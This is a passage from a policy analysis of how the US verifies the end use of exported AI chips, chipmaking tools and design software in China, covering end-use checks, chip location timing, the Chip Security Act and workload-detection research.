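BIS announced its new policy on 7 October 2022, the same day as its controls on advanced chips. Hughes Hubbard's *Commerce Imposes Sweeping Semiconductor Export Controls on China* (2022) explains the timetable. If a foreign government prevents a check for 60 days after BIS requests it, BIS starts the process of adding the company to the Unverified List. If another 60 days pass after the listing without a check, BIS starts moving the company to the Entity List. BIS can extend the deadlines if there is a good reason for the delay.

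The Unverified List is mostly an inconvenience compared with the Entity List. Exporters cannot use licence exceptions to ship to a listed company, and they need a signed statement from the company before shipping it goods that require no licence. On the day of the announcement, BIS added 31 Chinese organisations to the Unverified List, including the memory-chip maker YMTC, and removed nine others.

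Beijing responded quickly. In December 2022 Alan Estevez, then head of BIS, said that the Chinese ministry had become "more forthcoming", but he warned that its attitude had changed before (Export Compliance Daily's *BIS Seeing 'Better' End-Use Checks in China*). About six months later his colleague Matthew Axelrod told senators that BIS had completed more than 90 checks in seven months, according to Export Compliance Daily's *BIS Sees Surge in Completed End-Use Checks in China* (2023). Kurland put the total for the policy's first year at more than 130. That works out to about 13 checks a month at first and perhaps eight a month afterwards, which could simply mean that BIS had worked through its backlog.

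The threat of listing is a convincing explanation for the change, since the visits resumed within weeks of the policy. But the figures include all completed checks, whatever the result, and only at companies that Beijing allowed officials to inspect. If the ministry lets officials into only the less sensitive firms, even many favourable ratings are weak evidence about the sensitive ones.

The Commerce Department Office of Inspector General's *Audit of the Bureau of Industry and Security's Enforcement Efforts* (2026) has a longer series, which counts approved post-shipment checks in mainland China and Hong Kong together:

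| Fiscal year | Checks approved | Exports per check |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2020 | 84 | about 18,600 |
| 2021 | 84 | about 24,600 |
| 2022 | 62 | about 32,600 |
| 2023 | 238 | about 8,000 |
| 2024 | 174 | about 10,300 |

China allowed no checks on the mainland for more than two years before October 2022, so most of the checks approved for 2021 and 2022 were presumably in Hong Kong or did not happen at the time. The last column makes the coverage look worse than it is, because most exports are ordinary goods not worth inspecting. Even so, a Chinese company that diverts one shipment has little reason to fear a random check.

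The policy works only while companies believe that BIS will list them. In September 2025 BIS added 32 organisations to the Entity List, 23 of them in China, citing evasion of end-use checks among its reasons, according to Export Compliance Daily. But a long gap in listings began the next month, which makes the threat less convincing. Senator Elizabeth Warren criticised the gap in a letter published by the Senate Banking Committee (2026). If Beijing began refusing visits again, it might reasonably doubt that BIS would list companies in response.

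### Sovereignty and fairness

China's government regards inspections on its territory as a matter of sovereignty. In its view, American officials have no right to enter a Chinese company, so each visit is a form of cooperation between two ministries that either can withhold. It also believes that the United States uses national security as a pretext for holding back Chinese industry, so it considers both the export controls and the visits to enforce them unfair.

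The US replies that when a government prevents checks, BIS cannot resolve its concerns about diversion. BIS argued in its October 2022 rule that sustained and deliberate obstruction is therefore contrary to US national security and can by itself justify listing a company. When Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo visited China in August 2023, US officials explained what they expected from end-use checks and turned down requests to loosen controls on advanced technology, according to Export Compliance Daily's *Commerce Officials Talk Export Enforcement, End-Use Checks With China* (2023).

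China has a sovereign right to refuse entry to foreign officials, as the United States does to refuse sales to buyers it cannot check. The fairness objection is stronger when a particular company raises it. Heron might be eager to show its chips to an American officer but unable to make the ministry set a date. After four months, it could face the Entity List for a delay it did not cause. BIS accepts this because it cannot list the ministry but can put pressure on it by listing Heron.

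### Officers, money and records

The Senate subcommittee's majority staff concluded in December 2024 that Congress had not given BIS enough money to do its job. BIS's total budget was $191 million. After inflation, its budget for core export control work had been roughly flat since 2010, while the number of licences it handled had risen from about 20,000 in 2012 to more than 40,000 in 2023.

GAO's *Export Controls* (2025) reports that BIS's funding roughly doubled between the 2013 and 2024 fiscal years, and that its funded positions rose from 403 to 585. The subcommittee gave a bleaker picture, partly because it adjusted for inflation, counted only core functions and started from an earlier year.

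BIS had 11 export control officers abroad when the subcommittee reported. In March 2025, an advocacy group cited reports that only two BIS inspection officers covered all of China (Axios, 2025). By June 2025, BIS had 12 officers worldwide and wanted 30 (Axios, 2025). At the pace of the 2025 fiscal year, each of the 12 would have averaged about 135 checks a year.

The number has grown since then. Kessler (2026), in *FY27 BIS Budget*, told Congress that BIS had 25 enforcement officials overseas and wanted 65. He said enforcement resources were "spread too thin" and requested $301 million for them, up from $122 million. BIS's total request was $450 million, compared with $235 million the year before, according to Mondaq. More officers would help most in countries that let them work freely, because in China the ministry could still limit the number of visits.

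BIS also has problems with language skills and old computer systems. A former official told the House Foreign Affairs Committee's majority staff that BIS had one employee proficient in Mandarin when the official worked there. The Senate staff found that the main computer systems dated from 2006 and that the investigations database could not search the text inside documents. BIS estimated that modernising its systems would cost about $100 million.

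BIS also failed to follow up on some checks it had approved. Of the 642 in the table, 99 were still open when the Office of Inspector General examined them, and officers had never carried out 23 of those. Specialists should have opened an investigative lead in five cases but did not, and in 13 they left companies with bad results off the watch list. Managers learned about the backlog from the auditors, because the database does not alert anyone when a check is overdue. BIS accepted the recommendations but objected to the conclusion that its enforcement was inadequate, arguing that checks are only one part of it.

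The choice of targets was also haphazard. In the audit of Russia-related checks, one specialist searched transactions from the past 12 months and another went back as far as five years. Most of the specialists interviewed did not say they used BIS's targeting guidelines, and one had never heard of them. None recorded the analysis behind their choices, so nobody could tell later whether they had overlooked a more suspicious shipment.

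### What a favourable rating is worth

GAO's 2004 study is old but unusually informative because GAO staff read the reports of individual visits. They reviewed 428 post-shipment checks in eight countries, including China, from fiscal years 2000 to 2002. Officials had rated 82% of them favourable, but in 62 of these cases they had not seen the item. Sometimes it was at another site, or the customer had built it into a product or used it up.

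Officials also carried out 104 of the checks at the importer's office rather than at the end-user's location, and still rated 57 of those favourable. This would be a serious weakness for AI chips, which often pass through a distributor or a server maker. New Matrix, the company BIS approved to build H200s into servers, could have produced valid delivery papers for chips it had sent to someone else.

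Even an unfavourable check rarely led to a penalty. Commerce officials told GAO that none of their closed enforcement cases had begun with a post-shipment check. An unfavourable result still had to be investigated, and most of the evidence would be in a country where Commerce's agents could not investigate. The main benefit of the checks may therefore be deterrence, which is hard to measure because diversions that were prevented cannot be counted.

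### Inspecting a lithography machine

An inspector can easily confirm that an immersion lithography machine is in the right building because the machine is so large, though ASML's service engineers would probably notice a missing one before BIS did.

Engineers can also learn something about what a machine makes by inspecting it. Licences for chipmaking tools sometimes limit the feature size of the chips a fab may make with them. In February 2003 the Commerce Department gave a team of government engineers a day's training on a set of chipmaking tools and sent them to examine the tools in China. The team concluded that the company had complied with its licence. This is close to the best case for an inspection, because the licence condition concerned a physical property that trained people could check.

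A condition against military use is much harder to check. In the missile-guidance example, the order needed 40 hours of a machine's 7,000 working hours a year. An inspector who arrived at a random moment while the machine was running would have a 1 in 175 chance of seeing it print the military chips. The inspector would also have to recognise them, and could not tell from the pattern of transistors that the customer is an arms maker. A fab given several weeks' notice could run the order after the visit.

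The same limits apply to the etching machines that fabs use for gate-all-around transistors. If the fab let engineers read a machine's stored settings, they might be able to tell whether it was removing silicon-germanium from between layers of silicon. If it was, that would be good evidence that the fab was making or developing these transistors, but the settings would not identify the customer.

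### Counting servers

Servers are easier to count than chips from a fab, because each has a serial number that an inspector can compare with the seller's records. The inspector needs to check these numbers, not just see that servers are present. Prosecutors in the Supermicro case say that the defendants used dummy servers to mislead inspectors.

Random sampling can make it practical to inspect a large number of servers. Suppose Tencent received all 150,000 chips that BIS approved for it and put them in one place, in 18,750 servers with eight chips each. An inspector who chose 300 servers at random and spent a minute on each would finish in five hours. If 1% of the servers were missing, the inspector would have about a 95% chance of discovering at least one missing server.

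But if only two servers were missing, the chance of detecting this would be about 3%. Two servers hold sixteen chips, the number that a PLA laboratory requested in May 2025. So a short visit can detect large-scale smuggling but would usually miss a small military purchase. The calculation also assumes that the inspector chooses the servers. If Tencent chose them, the inspection would show only that those 300 were present.

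The servers may also be moved out the next day, or brought in just before the visit. Electronic location checks could cover the time between visits, but they would not identify who was using the servers. The laboratory that models hypersonic missiles could rent Heron's chips while an American officer stood beside them, and the officer would notice nothing unusual. To find the laboratory, the officer would need Heron's customer records and a way to check whether they were complete.

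### Software leaves little to see

Design software is the hardest of these products to inspect. GAO surveyed the agents who carried out checks and received 26 replies. About two-thirds found it easy to assess whether a customer was complying with licence conditions for computers and machine tools. For information systems, including software, about three-quarters found it difficult or neither easy nor difficult. An officer can see that a program is on a computer, but the customer may have another copy elsewhere, and the finished chip design is a file that fits on a small drive.

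In the Cadence case, an officer who went to the addresses on the customer's purchase orders and asked to see the hardware would probably not have found it, because it was on NUDT's campus. Its absence would have been a good reason to stop further sales. To inspect the hardware itself, the officer would have needed permission to enter a Chinese military site. Even there, an inspection could not have shown how many copies of the downloaded software the university had made.

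## What location data and computing records can establish

Officials who visit a data centre learn where its chips are on that day. Location verification, which uses technical methods to confirm where an AI chip is after its sale, could cover the time between visits. The method closest to wide use measures how long a chip takes to answer a message, which can give good evidence that the chip is in the right country. To find out who is using the chip and what for, officials need other records, most of which belong to whoever owns the chip or rents it out.

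### Timing a chip's reply

Each advanced AI chip contains its own secret cryptographic key. The chip can sign a message with this key, and the signature proves which chip produced it. Avellar and Grunewald (2026), in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, describe how to combine the signature with a clock. In outline:

1. A trusted server at a known location, called a landmark, sends the chip a random number and starts timing.
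2. The chip signs the number and sends it back.
3. The server stops timing and checks the signature. The number is new each time, so nobody can prepare the answer in advance.
4. The server converts the round-trip time into the greatest distance at which the chip could be.

Signals travel through optical fibre at about 200,000 km per second, or 200 km per millisecond, and they have to go out and back:

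greatest distance = 200 km × round-trip time in milliseconds ÷ 2

A 10-millisecond round trip therefore puts the chip within 1,000 km of the server. The chip is probably much closer, because cables rarely run straight and the chip needs time to sign. If signing always takes at least 4 milliseconds, the signal travelled for at most 6, and the limit falls to 600 km.

Every source of delay makes the chip look further away than it is, so a fast reply is strong evidence that the chip is nearby, but a slow one proves very little. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp, Hodgkins and colleagues, 2025) points out that the delay over a given distance varies with the route and with congestion. The server can reduce this problem by repeating the test many times and keeping the fastest reply, and can narrow down the location by combining results from several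 landmarks.

Suppose a company says its chips are in Singapore, where there is a landmark server. Shenzhen is about 2,600 km away, so a reply from there would take at least 26 milliseconds. If the chips reply in 3 milliseconds, they are within 300 km of the server, so they cannot be in China.

The same method can't reliably detect a move within a city. If a company in Beijing moves a chip to a weapons institute 10 km away, the round-trip time changes by at most 0.1 milliseconds, and ordinary network traffic can easily change it by more. Chips near a border are also difficult to locate on the correct side. Hanoi is only about 150 km from China, which corresponds to a difference of 1.5 milliseconds in round-trip time.

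This matters for the H200s that BIS has licensed for sale to Chinese companies. Those chips are supposed to be in China, so confirming their location doesn't show whether the armed forces have them. A landmark server in Beijing could at least distinguish chips there from chips in Changsha, the home of the National University of Defense Technology (NUDT), because a reply from Changsha would take at least 13 milliseconds. But someone would have to run a trusted server in China, and the check would still miss chips in a military laboratory in Beijing.

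### Ways around the clock

A smuggler can pass a location test with a loose time limit by using a more direct connection, even though signals in fibre can't be sped up. Suppose replies from Shenzhen normally take 40 milliseconds over the public internet, and the server accepts anything under 35 as proof that a chip is outside China. A direct private line might cut the reply time to 28. Avellar and Grunewald list such fast connections among the known methods of evasion. The server could accept only replies that are too fast to be physically possible from China, but it would then need landmarks closer to the honest owners. The physical limit also depends on the medium. Radio signals travel at about 300,000 km per second, so a chip with a radio link could be up to 1,500 km away and still answer in 10 milliseconds.

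A smuggler could also break into a landmark server and falsify its measurements, or extract a chip's key and put it in a computer in Singapore that responds in place of the chip. How hard this would be depends on the chip's security. Scher and Thiergart, in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025), write that the H100 appears to have some protection against reinstalling old firmware, the chip's built-in software, but is probably not secure enough. They expected tracking by signal delay to take two to four years to develop and to be fairly imprecise. Avellar and Grunewald are more optimistic and include it among methods that could be ready in about a year, partly because a rudimentary prototype has already worked on H100s.

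Leaving the chip off the network would be simpler. A chip can respond only when it has power and a connection, so the method does not cover shipping or storage, and a military laboratory may well keep its computers offline. If all 2,000 chips in an order stopped responding, the seller would have good reason to investigate. A few unresponsive chips would be less informative because chips break. Avellar and Grunewald cite a study of 1,056 Nvidia chips at an American supercomputing centre, where staff replaced about 0.45% a year. At that rate, Tencent would each year replace about 675 of the 150,000 chips BIS approved for it, so sixteen that had gone to a PLA laboratory would not stand out.

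For chips that do not report their location, Avellar and Grunewald suggest that BIS pick serial numbers at random and give each owner 24 to 48 hours to send the chip to a US embassy or similar office, which would inspect and return it. This works even if the chip is switched off, and the short deadline makes it hard to bring one back from another country. But BIS would need a registry of who owns which chip, and embassy staff would need to recognise chips with false serial numbers. Live video tours are another option, though owners might fake them with AI.

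Timing replies is cheap by comparison. Avellar and Grunewald estimate that the firmware would cost under $1 million and the landmark servers $2.5–12.5 million a year. At $30,000 a chip, $12.5 million would buy about 400 H200s.

### Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence

In December 2025 Nvidia announced that it was developing software to help data centres monitor their chips' performance, temperature and power use. It presented the product mainly as a way to keep equipment running. According to TechInformed, relaying a Reuters report, a program that customers install could also estimate which country a chip was in from the time taken to communicate with Nvidia's servers.

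Fleet Intelligence, the anti-smuggling software that Jensen Huang mentioned to senators, is now generally available. According to Nvidia, the installed program sends readings to an online service, which gives the owner an inventory of chips, health checks and alerts. The service can also use cryptographic signatures to check the chips' integrity.

Fleet Intelligence has two large limitations for this purpose. First, customers choose whether to install it, which Tom's Hardware considers a weakness against smugglers because they can decline. Second, it does not fully support older chips. Saturn Cloud's *NVIDIA Fleet Intelligence* lists the Hopper generation, which includes the H200, as supported for monitoring but not for cryptographic verification. An owner of H200s could therefore see the chips' readings but would lack signed proof that the readings came from genuine chips. The restriction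 seems to be in the service rather than the hardware, because the prototype that Avellar and Grunewald describe ran on H100s, which are also Hopper chips.

Nvidia could require buyers to install the software as a condition of sale. It would then have reason to question any buyer who refused or whose chips stopped reporting. The software would be much more useful if it were required than if it were optional, because honest owners would have to report, which would make missing chips easier to notice.

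### The Chip Security Act

The Chip Security Act, introduced in Congress in May 2025, would make the Commerce Department require security mechanisms for exported advanced chips. In the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairman Mast, HFAC, Advances Chip Security Act* (2026), committee chairman Brian Mast says that the United States needs confidence that the chips "don't end up in the hands of the Chinese military".

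The narrower text that the committee approved in March 2026 requires a mechanism that can reliably show whether a chip "has been illegally diverted to destinations of concern" (quoted in Rehman, 2026, *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*). If BIS has licensed a chip for Alibaba's data centre in China, its presence there is not diversion, even if Alibaba later rents it to a military university. The mechanism would be useful mainly for chips sold to other countries, such as those that smugglers send through Malaysia.

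The bill would also accept inspections of data centres or companies' own attestations instead of electronic tracking, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026), which relays an MIT Technology Review report. The Commerce Department would choose the method and would have up to a year after enactment to impose the requirement. Rehman, who says she has no legal background, objects that "periodic" inspections need not be random, so an owner might have time to move chips back before the inspectors came. She also thinks a year is too long. Commerce could answer both objections by acting early and choosing inspection dates at random, but the bill does not require it to.

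The Semiconductor Industry Association, whose members include Nvidia, opposed the bill in March 2026 and called its tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman who co-sponsored the bill, said Nvidia representatives had told him privately, but not in writing, that they could implement the measures. Nvidia did not respond to the magazine's request for confirmation. Nvidia has developed software that estimates which country a chip is in, so "infeasible" seems too strong for country-level tracking. "Untested" is fairer, because few owners have yet had a reason to try to deceive the software.

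The Chip Security Act is now close to passing. Senate Banking Committee chair Tim Scott signalled support for a group of chip bills on 3 December, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). On 8 December, negotiators included the act in the annual defence bill, along with the MATCH Act on chipmaking equipment. Techkoll's *Förslag till amerikansk försvarslag innehåller tre lagar om chipexport till Kina* (2026) reported the next day that the text was going to the House Rules Committee and that both chambers still had to vote. Bloomberg expected Congress to pass the controls within days, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *House defense bill adds AI Overwatch, Chip Security and Match Acts* (2026).

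### Objections to tracked chips

Some owners worry that if outsiders can query a chip, they might also be able to attack it or switch it off. Nvidia says the software contains no kill switch, according to Wccftech. The location check needs very little access because the chip only has to sign a number, and Avellar and Grunewald propose limiting the check's connection to the rest of the chip. Owners still have to trust that Nvidia's firmware does only this, but they already run Nvidia's firmware and drivers, so a well-designed check would probably add only a little risk.

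Privacy is a bigger problem for the full monitoring service than for the timing check. If the check shows that a chip is in Malaysia, Nvidia learns little that is not on the invoice. A continuous record of power use is more sensitive because it could show when a company was training a large model, which its competitors would like to know. A government that only wanted to verify location could require the timing check and leave the rest of the service optional.

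Chinese buyers have another reason to distrust tracked chips, which would send data to an American company bound by American law. Chinese authorities have already alleged that Nvidia's chips and services contain backdoors, kill switches or spyware, which Nvidia denies, according to Briefly's *Nvidia developing new service to track GPU health, location*. A tracking requirement could persuade more Chinese buyers to choose Huawei.

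For chips sold outside China, supporters of tracking can argue that honest owners lose little by proving which country their chips are in. This argument is weaker for chips lawfully in China, because tracking them would upset the buyer and give the United States information it mostly already has. Tracking might also discourage the PLA from using American chips, which Nvidia says the PLA already avoids. However, a PLA laboratory that wanted the chips anyway could keep them offline, and tracking would then reveal nothing about them.

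### What a cloud company knows about its customers

Location checks don't help identify a military user who rents chips, because the chips stay where they should be. The cloud company has account and payment records and can see the network addresses from which customers log in. It could notice if a supposed games developer logged in every day from NUDT's campus. But a customer can hide its address by connecting through another network.

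Avellar and Grunewald rate the effectiveness of several ways to improve these checks. They give a medium rating to an enhanced customer check, in which software searches corporate filings for hidden links to restricted organisations, and note that it screens buyers before a sale but can't monitor them afterwards. They give a low rating to comparing the declared use with the customer's line of business. This might expose an aerospace consultancy that claims to be designing drugs, but not a laboratory at a large university, which could plausibly be doing almost any kind of research. They also propose auditing how much computing a cloud company has provided to each customer, which they rate as medium. They rate timing a chip's reply as high, so they are more confident about establishing where a chip is than who is using it and why.

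The January 2026 conditions for H200 licences require some of this information. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security, the exporter's list of remote users covers China, Belarus, Cuba, Iran, Macau, North Korea, Russia and Venezuela. ArentFox Schiff's *BIS Relaxes Export License Review for H200 Chips to China and Macau* describes the list as covering users of "Infrastructure-as-a-Service", who rent the computers themselves. A military unit that only sends questions to an AI model run by the cloud company rents no computers, so the exporter apparently would not have to list it.

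### The November 2026 rule on remote access

For years, US export rules did not treat renting out computing as an export. BIS took this position in a January 2009 advisory opinion and reaffirmed it in 2014, as the law firm Wiley explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026).

The November 2026 rule narrowed this exemption for data centres that rent Chinese companies more than 12,000,000 units of processing performance, or about 760 H200 chips. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), the Treasury Department and the National Security Council wrote the rule and directed the bureau to issue it.

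The rule requires data centres, chip exporters and foreign fabs to carry out "robust due diligence" on customers, including checks for any direct or indirect Chinese ownership or control. The Bureau of Industry and Security will review licence applications case by case. Data centres that were already renting this much computing to Chinese companies have until 17 February 2027, 90 days from 19 November, to get a licence or "face future export restrictions". Morrison Foerster calls some of the rule's statements about the legality of earlier rentals "contestable", which seems reasonable given the 2009 opinion.

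To apply the threshold, an operator needs to know how much computing it provides to Chinese companies in total and which of its data centres count as linked. Suppose it rents 700 H200s to Chinese customers at each of two sites. Each site provides about 11.1 million units, which is under the limit. The operator can rent out all 1,400 chips without a licence unless the sites share work and data as a single system, in which case they count together and the total of 22.2 million needs one. Morrison Foerster advises companies with several sites to consider keeping computing for Chinese customers separate.

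The threshold measures how fast the rented chips can work, so it appears to take no account of how long a customer uses them. A military laboratory could therefore do a great deal of work within the limit by renting fewer chips for longer. A Chinese company that rented 500 H200s for a year would stay under the threshold and use 4.4 million chip-hours, about 90 times the 48,000 used by a company that exceeded it by renting 2,000 for one day.

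The rule makes cloud companies find out who owns their customers, which many had little legal reason to do before. It also lets BIS ask about military use when it reviews a licence application. But a provider could comply without learning what any customer was working on.

### Telling one kind of computing from another

Researchers have tried to use physical measurements of a chip to identify what work it is doing. Most of this research aims to detect AI training, because proposed international agreements would limit large training runs.

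Training runs data through a model, calculates how much each parameter contributed to the errors, and then adjusts the parameters. Inference, which is using the model to answer questions, involves only the first step. The second step takes about twice as many calculations as the first, and the third has its own pattern of memory use, so training leaves traces that are hard to hide.

In *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, Rahman and Tajdari (2026) recorded nine readings that Nvidia chips already provide, including power, temperature, memory use and the flow of data to and from the chip. They took these readings once a second, collected 1,404 runs on nine chip models, and trained a classifier to distinguish training from everything else. Over five rounds, they then designed ways to disguise training and improved the classifier in response.

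In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) clamped a probe around the power cable of one H200 chip and measured the current 10 million times a second. They recorded 930 five-second samples of 17 language models and 25 other kinds of work, plus 680 samples of training that they had disguised.

| | Rahman and Tajdari | Gargiulo and Kulp |
| --- | --- | --- |
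| Signal | The chip's own readings | Current in the power cable |
| Categories | Training or not training | Training, inference or non-AI work |
| Accuracy on the main test | 98.2% | 97% |
| Detection of the hardest disguises | 43–87% | 48–88%, or at least 98% with an extra rule |
| What the method needs | Readings that nobody has falsified | A probe at the data centre |

The disguise that Gargiulo and Kulp found hardest to detect adjusted only a small add-on to the model and mixed these brief adjustments with ordinary inference. The extra rule looks for a short dip in power during each adjustment. The four disguises they tested also cut training speed by 28–69%.

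A cloud company checking on a customer can trust the chip's readings because it controls its own computers. An outside inspector cannot trust them if the data centre's owner is the suspect, because the owner could replay readings from innocent work. The probe avoids this problem, but it has to be on the premises, probably all the time, and Gargiulo and Kulp tested it on one chip. *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* (Saleh K., 2026) explores a third approach for cases where neither the computer nor the chip is trustworthy, which infers how busy the chip is from changes in timing and memory delays.

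A classifier that is 98% accurate can still raise many false alarms. In Rahman and Tajdari's test, the classifier caught 98.9% of training but flagged 3.06% of other work. Suppose 50 of a data centre's 1,000 chips are training models. The classifier would correctly flag about 49 of them and wrongly flag about 29 of the other 950, so more than a third of its alarms would be false. An inspector could reduce false alarms by raising the threshold for flagging a chip, but would then miss more training.

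### Why the kind of work does not reveal its purpose

Even a classifier that labelled every computing job correctly could not distinguish training a network to find warships from training one to find tumours. The chip can run the same instructions for both, so the classifier would label both "training".

The university laboratory that models hypersonic missiles simulates air flowing over a surface, which doesn't require AI. The classifier would therefore label its computing "non-AI work," the same category as weather forecasts and video rendering, and a monitoring system built to find large training runs would not flag it.

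More detailed labels could help a little. Rahman and Tajdari cite a method called WAVE that distinguishes families of inference with 87–93% accuracy, though it increases running time by 1,200–5,300%. Some types of computing also suggest a military user more strongly than others. The PLA cyber unit that sought servers to run the password-cracking program hashcat would have produced a long series of hash calculations that a classifier might learn to recognise. But companies that test their clients' security also run hashcat.

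Under some conditions, physical signals can also reveal content. Gargiulo and Kulp mention attacks that reconstructed users' text from the way certain language models divide work among their parts. An inspector who could read a customer's text might notice military questions. But the inspector would also be reading every other customer's text, so no cloud company could offer confidentiality. The main advantage Rahman and Tajdari claim for their method is that it does not access the data.

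Computing records are most useful when someone already has reason to suspect a customer. For example, a procurement notice might show that a PLA institute hired a software firm in March, and a cloud company's records might show that the firm rented 400 chips for training that month. Together, the two are decent evidence of military use, but the rental record alone would look like thousands of others.

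### Logs from lithography machines and design software

Lithography machines keep records too, because engineers need them to trace faults. A typical log shows when the machine exposed each batch of wafers, and which settings and mask it used. ASML's engineers may see some of this when they service a machine, but fabs have commercial reasons to keep the details confidential.

A complete log would include exposures made when no inspector was present. In the missile-guidance example, it would contain all 8,000 exposures for the military order. But it would identify the mask by a code the fab had chosen, so the inspector would still need the fab's order book to find the customer.

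An inspector could also compare the log with the orders to look for wafers that no customer had paid for, but a military order could be hidden among test wafers and repeated work. If these made up just 1% of the machine's 1.4 million annual exposures, they would account for 14,000, more than the whole military order. The fab would also have no need to hide the order if it came from an ordinary-looking design firm.

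Design software often depends on a licence server, a computer that gives users permission to run the program. When an engineer opens the software, it requests a licence from the server, which can record the user's name, the computer, the tool and the time. If the customer owns the server, the customer also keeps the log, and the supplier may see it only during an audit or if the software sends usage data back.

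In the Cadence case, such a log might have listed computers on NUDT's campus, which would have been better evidence than the name on the purchase orders. But Cadence already had NUDT email addresses in its customer database, and its compliance staff did not review the account for years. A log would therefore have helped only if someone outside the sales team had read it.

Licence keys also give the supplier some control after the sale. If a key expires every year, the supplier can review the customer before renewing it. The Bureau of Industry and Security clarified in December 2024 how its controls apply to certain keys of this kind. But a customer that has removed the licence check from its copy needs no key and leaves no entries in the log.

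A supplier that runs the software on its own servers has the fullest records of who uses it, because every user has to log in. But it might not need a licence to serve those users. According to Wiley, BIS has historically held that providing this access is not an export if the servers are in the United States and foreign users receive no code, licence key or controlled technology.

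## What adequate verification would require

In February 2026 Brian Mast, chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, said he wanted "to get to the point of no Chinese military end-users", according to Bloomberg Government's *AI Chip Sale Limits to China Is Top Priority for House Chair* (2026). Screening buyers cannot achieve that, because even a very good screen would clear some military suppliers by mistake and could not detect what buyers do with the goods later.

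### Why a good screen still clears some suppliers

All the numbers in this example are invented. A thousand Chinese firms apply to buy AI chips, and 50 of them supply the armed forces. A screen catches 80% of these suppliers and wrongly flags 10% of the other firms:

| | Supply the military | Do not | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Flagged | 40 | 95 | 135 |
| Cleared | 10 | 855 | 865 |
| All applicants | 50 | 950 | 1,000 |

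The screen is useful, since 5% of the applicants were military suppliers but only about 1.2% of the cleared firms are. However, officials issue many licences. If they license 100 of the cleared firms at random, the chance that at least one supplies the military is about 71%. (Each of the ten missed suppliers has roughly an 88% chance of escaping the draw, and all ten escape about 29% of the time.)

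A smaller group of buyers is less likely to include a military supplier. About two dozen firms had permission to buy or handle the H200s and similar chips that BIS licensed, and a random sample of 24 cleared firms would include a military supplier about 25% of the time. BIS did not choose the firms at random, and a company like Tencent is easier to investigate than most, though it also has far more customers of its own.

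Bringing the chance of licensing a supplier close to zero would take an extraordinarily accurate screen. Even if the screen caught 49 of the 50 suppliers, officials who licensed 100 of the cleared firms would still have a 12% chance of licensing the one it missed. Officials could also put the 865 cleared firms through a second screen as accurate as the first. If the two screens' errors were independent, only two suppliers would remain, and the chance of licensing at least one would fall from 71% to about 24%. But the second screen would wrongly flag about 85 more firms, bringing the total wrongly flagged to about 180.

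The two screens' mistakes are unlikely to be independent, because the same cover story could get past both. Nobody knows the error rates. To measure how many military suppliers a screen misses, BIS would need a sample of firms whose customers it already knew, but the missed suppliers are the ones it knows least about.

Screening at the time of sale also can't detect chips that are later resold or rented to military users. Suppose each of the 100 licensed firms has a 1% chance each year of making such a transfer. If the firms act independently, the chance that at least one has done so is 63% after one year and 95% after three.

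### What officials would have to watch

Officials would therefore need to keep watching after the sale, and in a different way for each product:

| Product | What to observe | For how long | Whose consent | What would remain unknown |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GAA tools and design software | Where the tools are, which recipes they run and who orders the chips; for software, who uses it and on which designs | The tool's working life, including any resale; for software, as long as a copy works | The fab or software user, its customers and the Chinese government | Who will use a process still in development; what happens to copied software and designs |
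| Lithography machine | Every exposure, the owner of each mask, and the later sales of the chips | The machine's working life, plus the time the chips take to reach equipment makers | The fab, chip designers, distributors and the Chinese government | Which standard chips end up in weapons |
| AI chip | Where it is, who is using it, what for, and who gets the resulting models | Until someone destroys the chip, and longer for the models | The data centre, its customers and the government of the country it is in | What offline chips do; the real purpose of ordinary-looking work; who has copies of a model |

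With gate-all-around (GAA) tools, there may be no military user to find until the fab has finished developing its process. Officials could check that the tools stay on the declared production line and that the line runs the declared process, but they would have to measure this themselves rather than rely on the fab's declarations. In *Protecting the Foundation*, his 2025 testimony to Congress for the Council on Foreign Relations, Chris McGuire lists new SMIC sites in Beijing, Shanghai and Tianjin that are publicly 28 nm projects. He says the evidence suggests they are working on much more advanced processes.

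Verifying how lithography machines are used would mostly mean tracing the chips they make. If a fab made 300 designs and each went to 20 equipment makers, officials would have 6,000 commercial relationships to check, not counting distributors. They would also have to keep tracking the machine after the fab sold it, when it might become more useful to an arms maker. GAO warned in 2008 that the market for used equipment could help China make military chips, because weapons generally use older technology.

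ASML could refuse to service any DUV machine in China whose owner withheld the exposure logs. McGuire thinks that China probably couldn't keep these machines running without ASML's help. But he wants to stop the servicing, so that China's existing advanced production deteriorates. That would also remove the engineers from allied countries who still work on site at advanced fabs, including SMIC's and Huawei's, and who are best placed to notice what the fabs are doing.

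For AI chips, officials would have to track the trained models as well as the hardware. The Bureau of Industry and Security says the January 2026 conditions for H200s require a buyer that rents out computing to promise not to let a military user operate any algorithm trained on the chips, even remotely. But a company that publishes a model for anyone to download can't control who runs it, and the PLA has already sought systems built on models from Alibaba and DeepSeek. To keep the promise, a buyer would probably have to stop publishing the models it trains on H200s. Officials could easily check whether it had published one, but not whether an employee had privately copied one for an army institute.

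For equipment and chips inside China, all of these schemes need the cooperation of the Chinese government, which once blocked ordinary end-use checks for more than two years. They also need cooperation from companies that do no military work. For example, a Chinese phone maker would have to show foreign officials its unreleased chip designs, or at least the orders for them, to help show that a fab's other customers were not military. It could reasonably fear that the information would reach American competitors.

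### Validated end-users

Under its 2007 "validated end-user" programme, BIS vetted Chinese companies once and let those it approved receive certain goods without individual licences. BIS expected this to free up time for investigating lesser-known buyers. It could have saved a lot of time, since the first five approved companies had accounted for 18% of the exports that BIS licensed to China in 2006.

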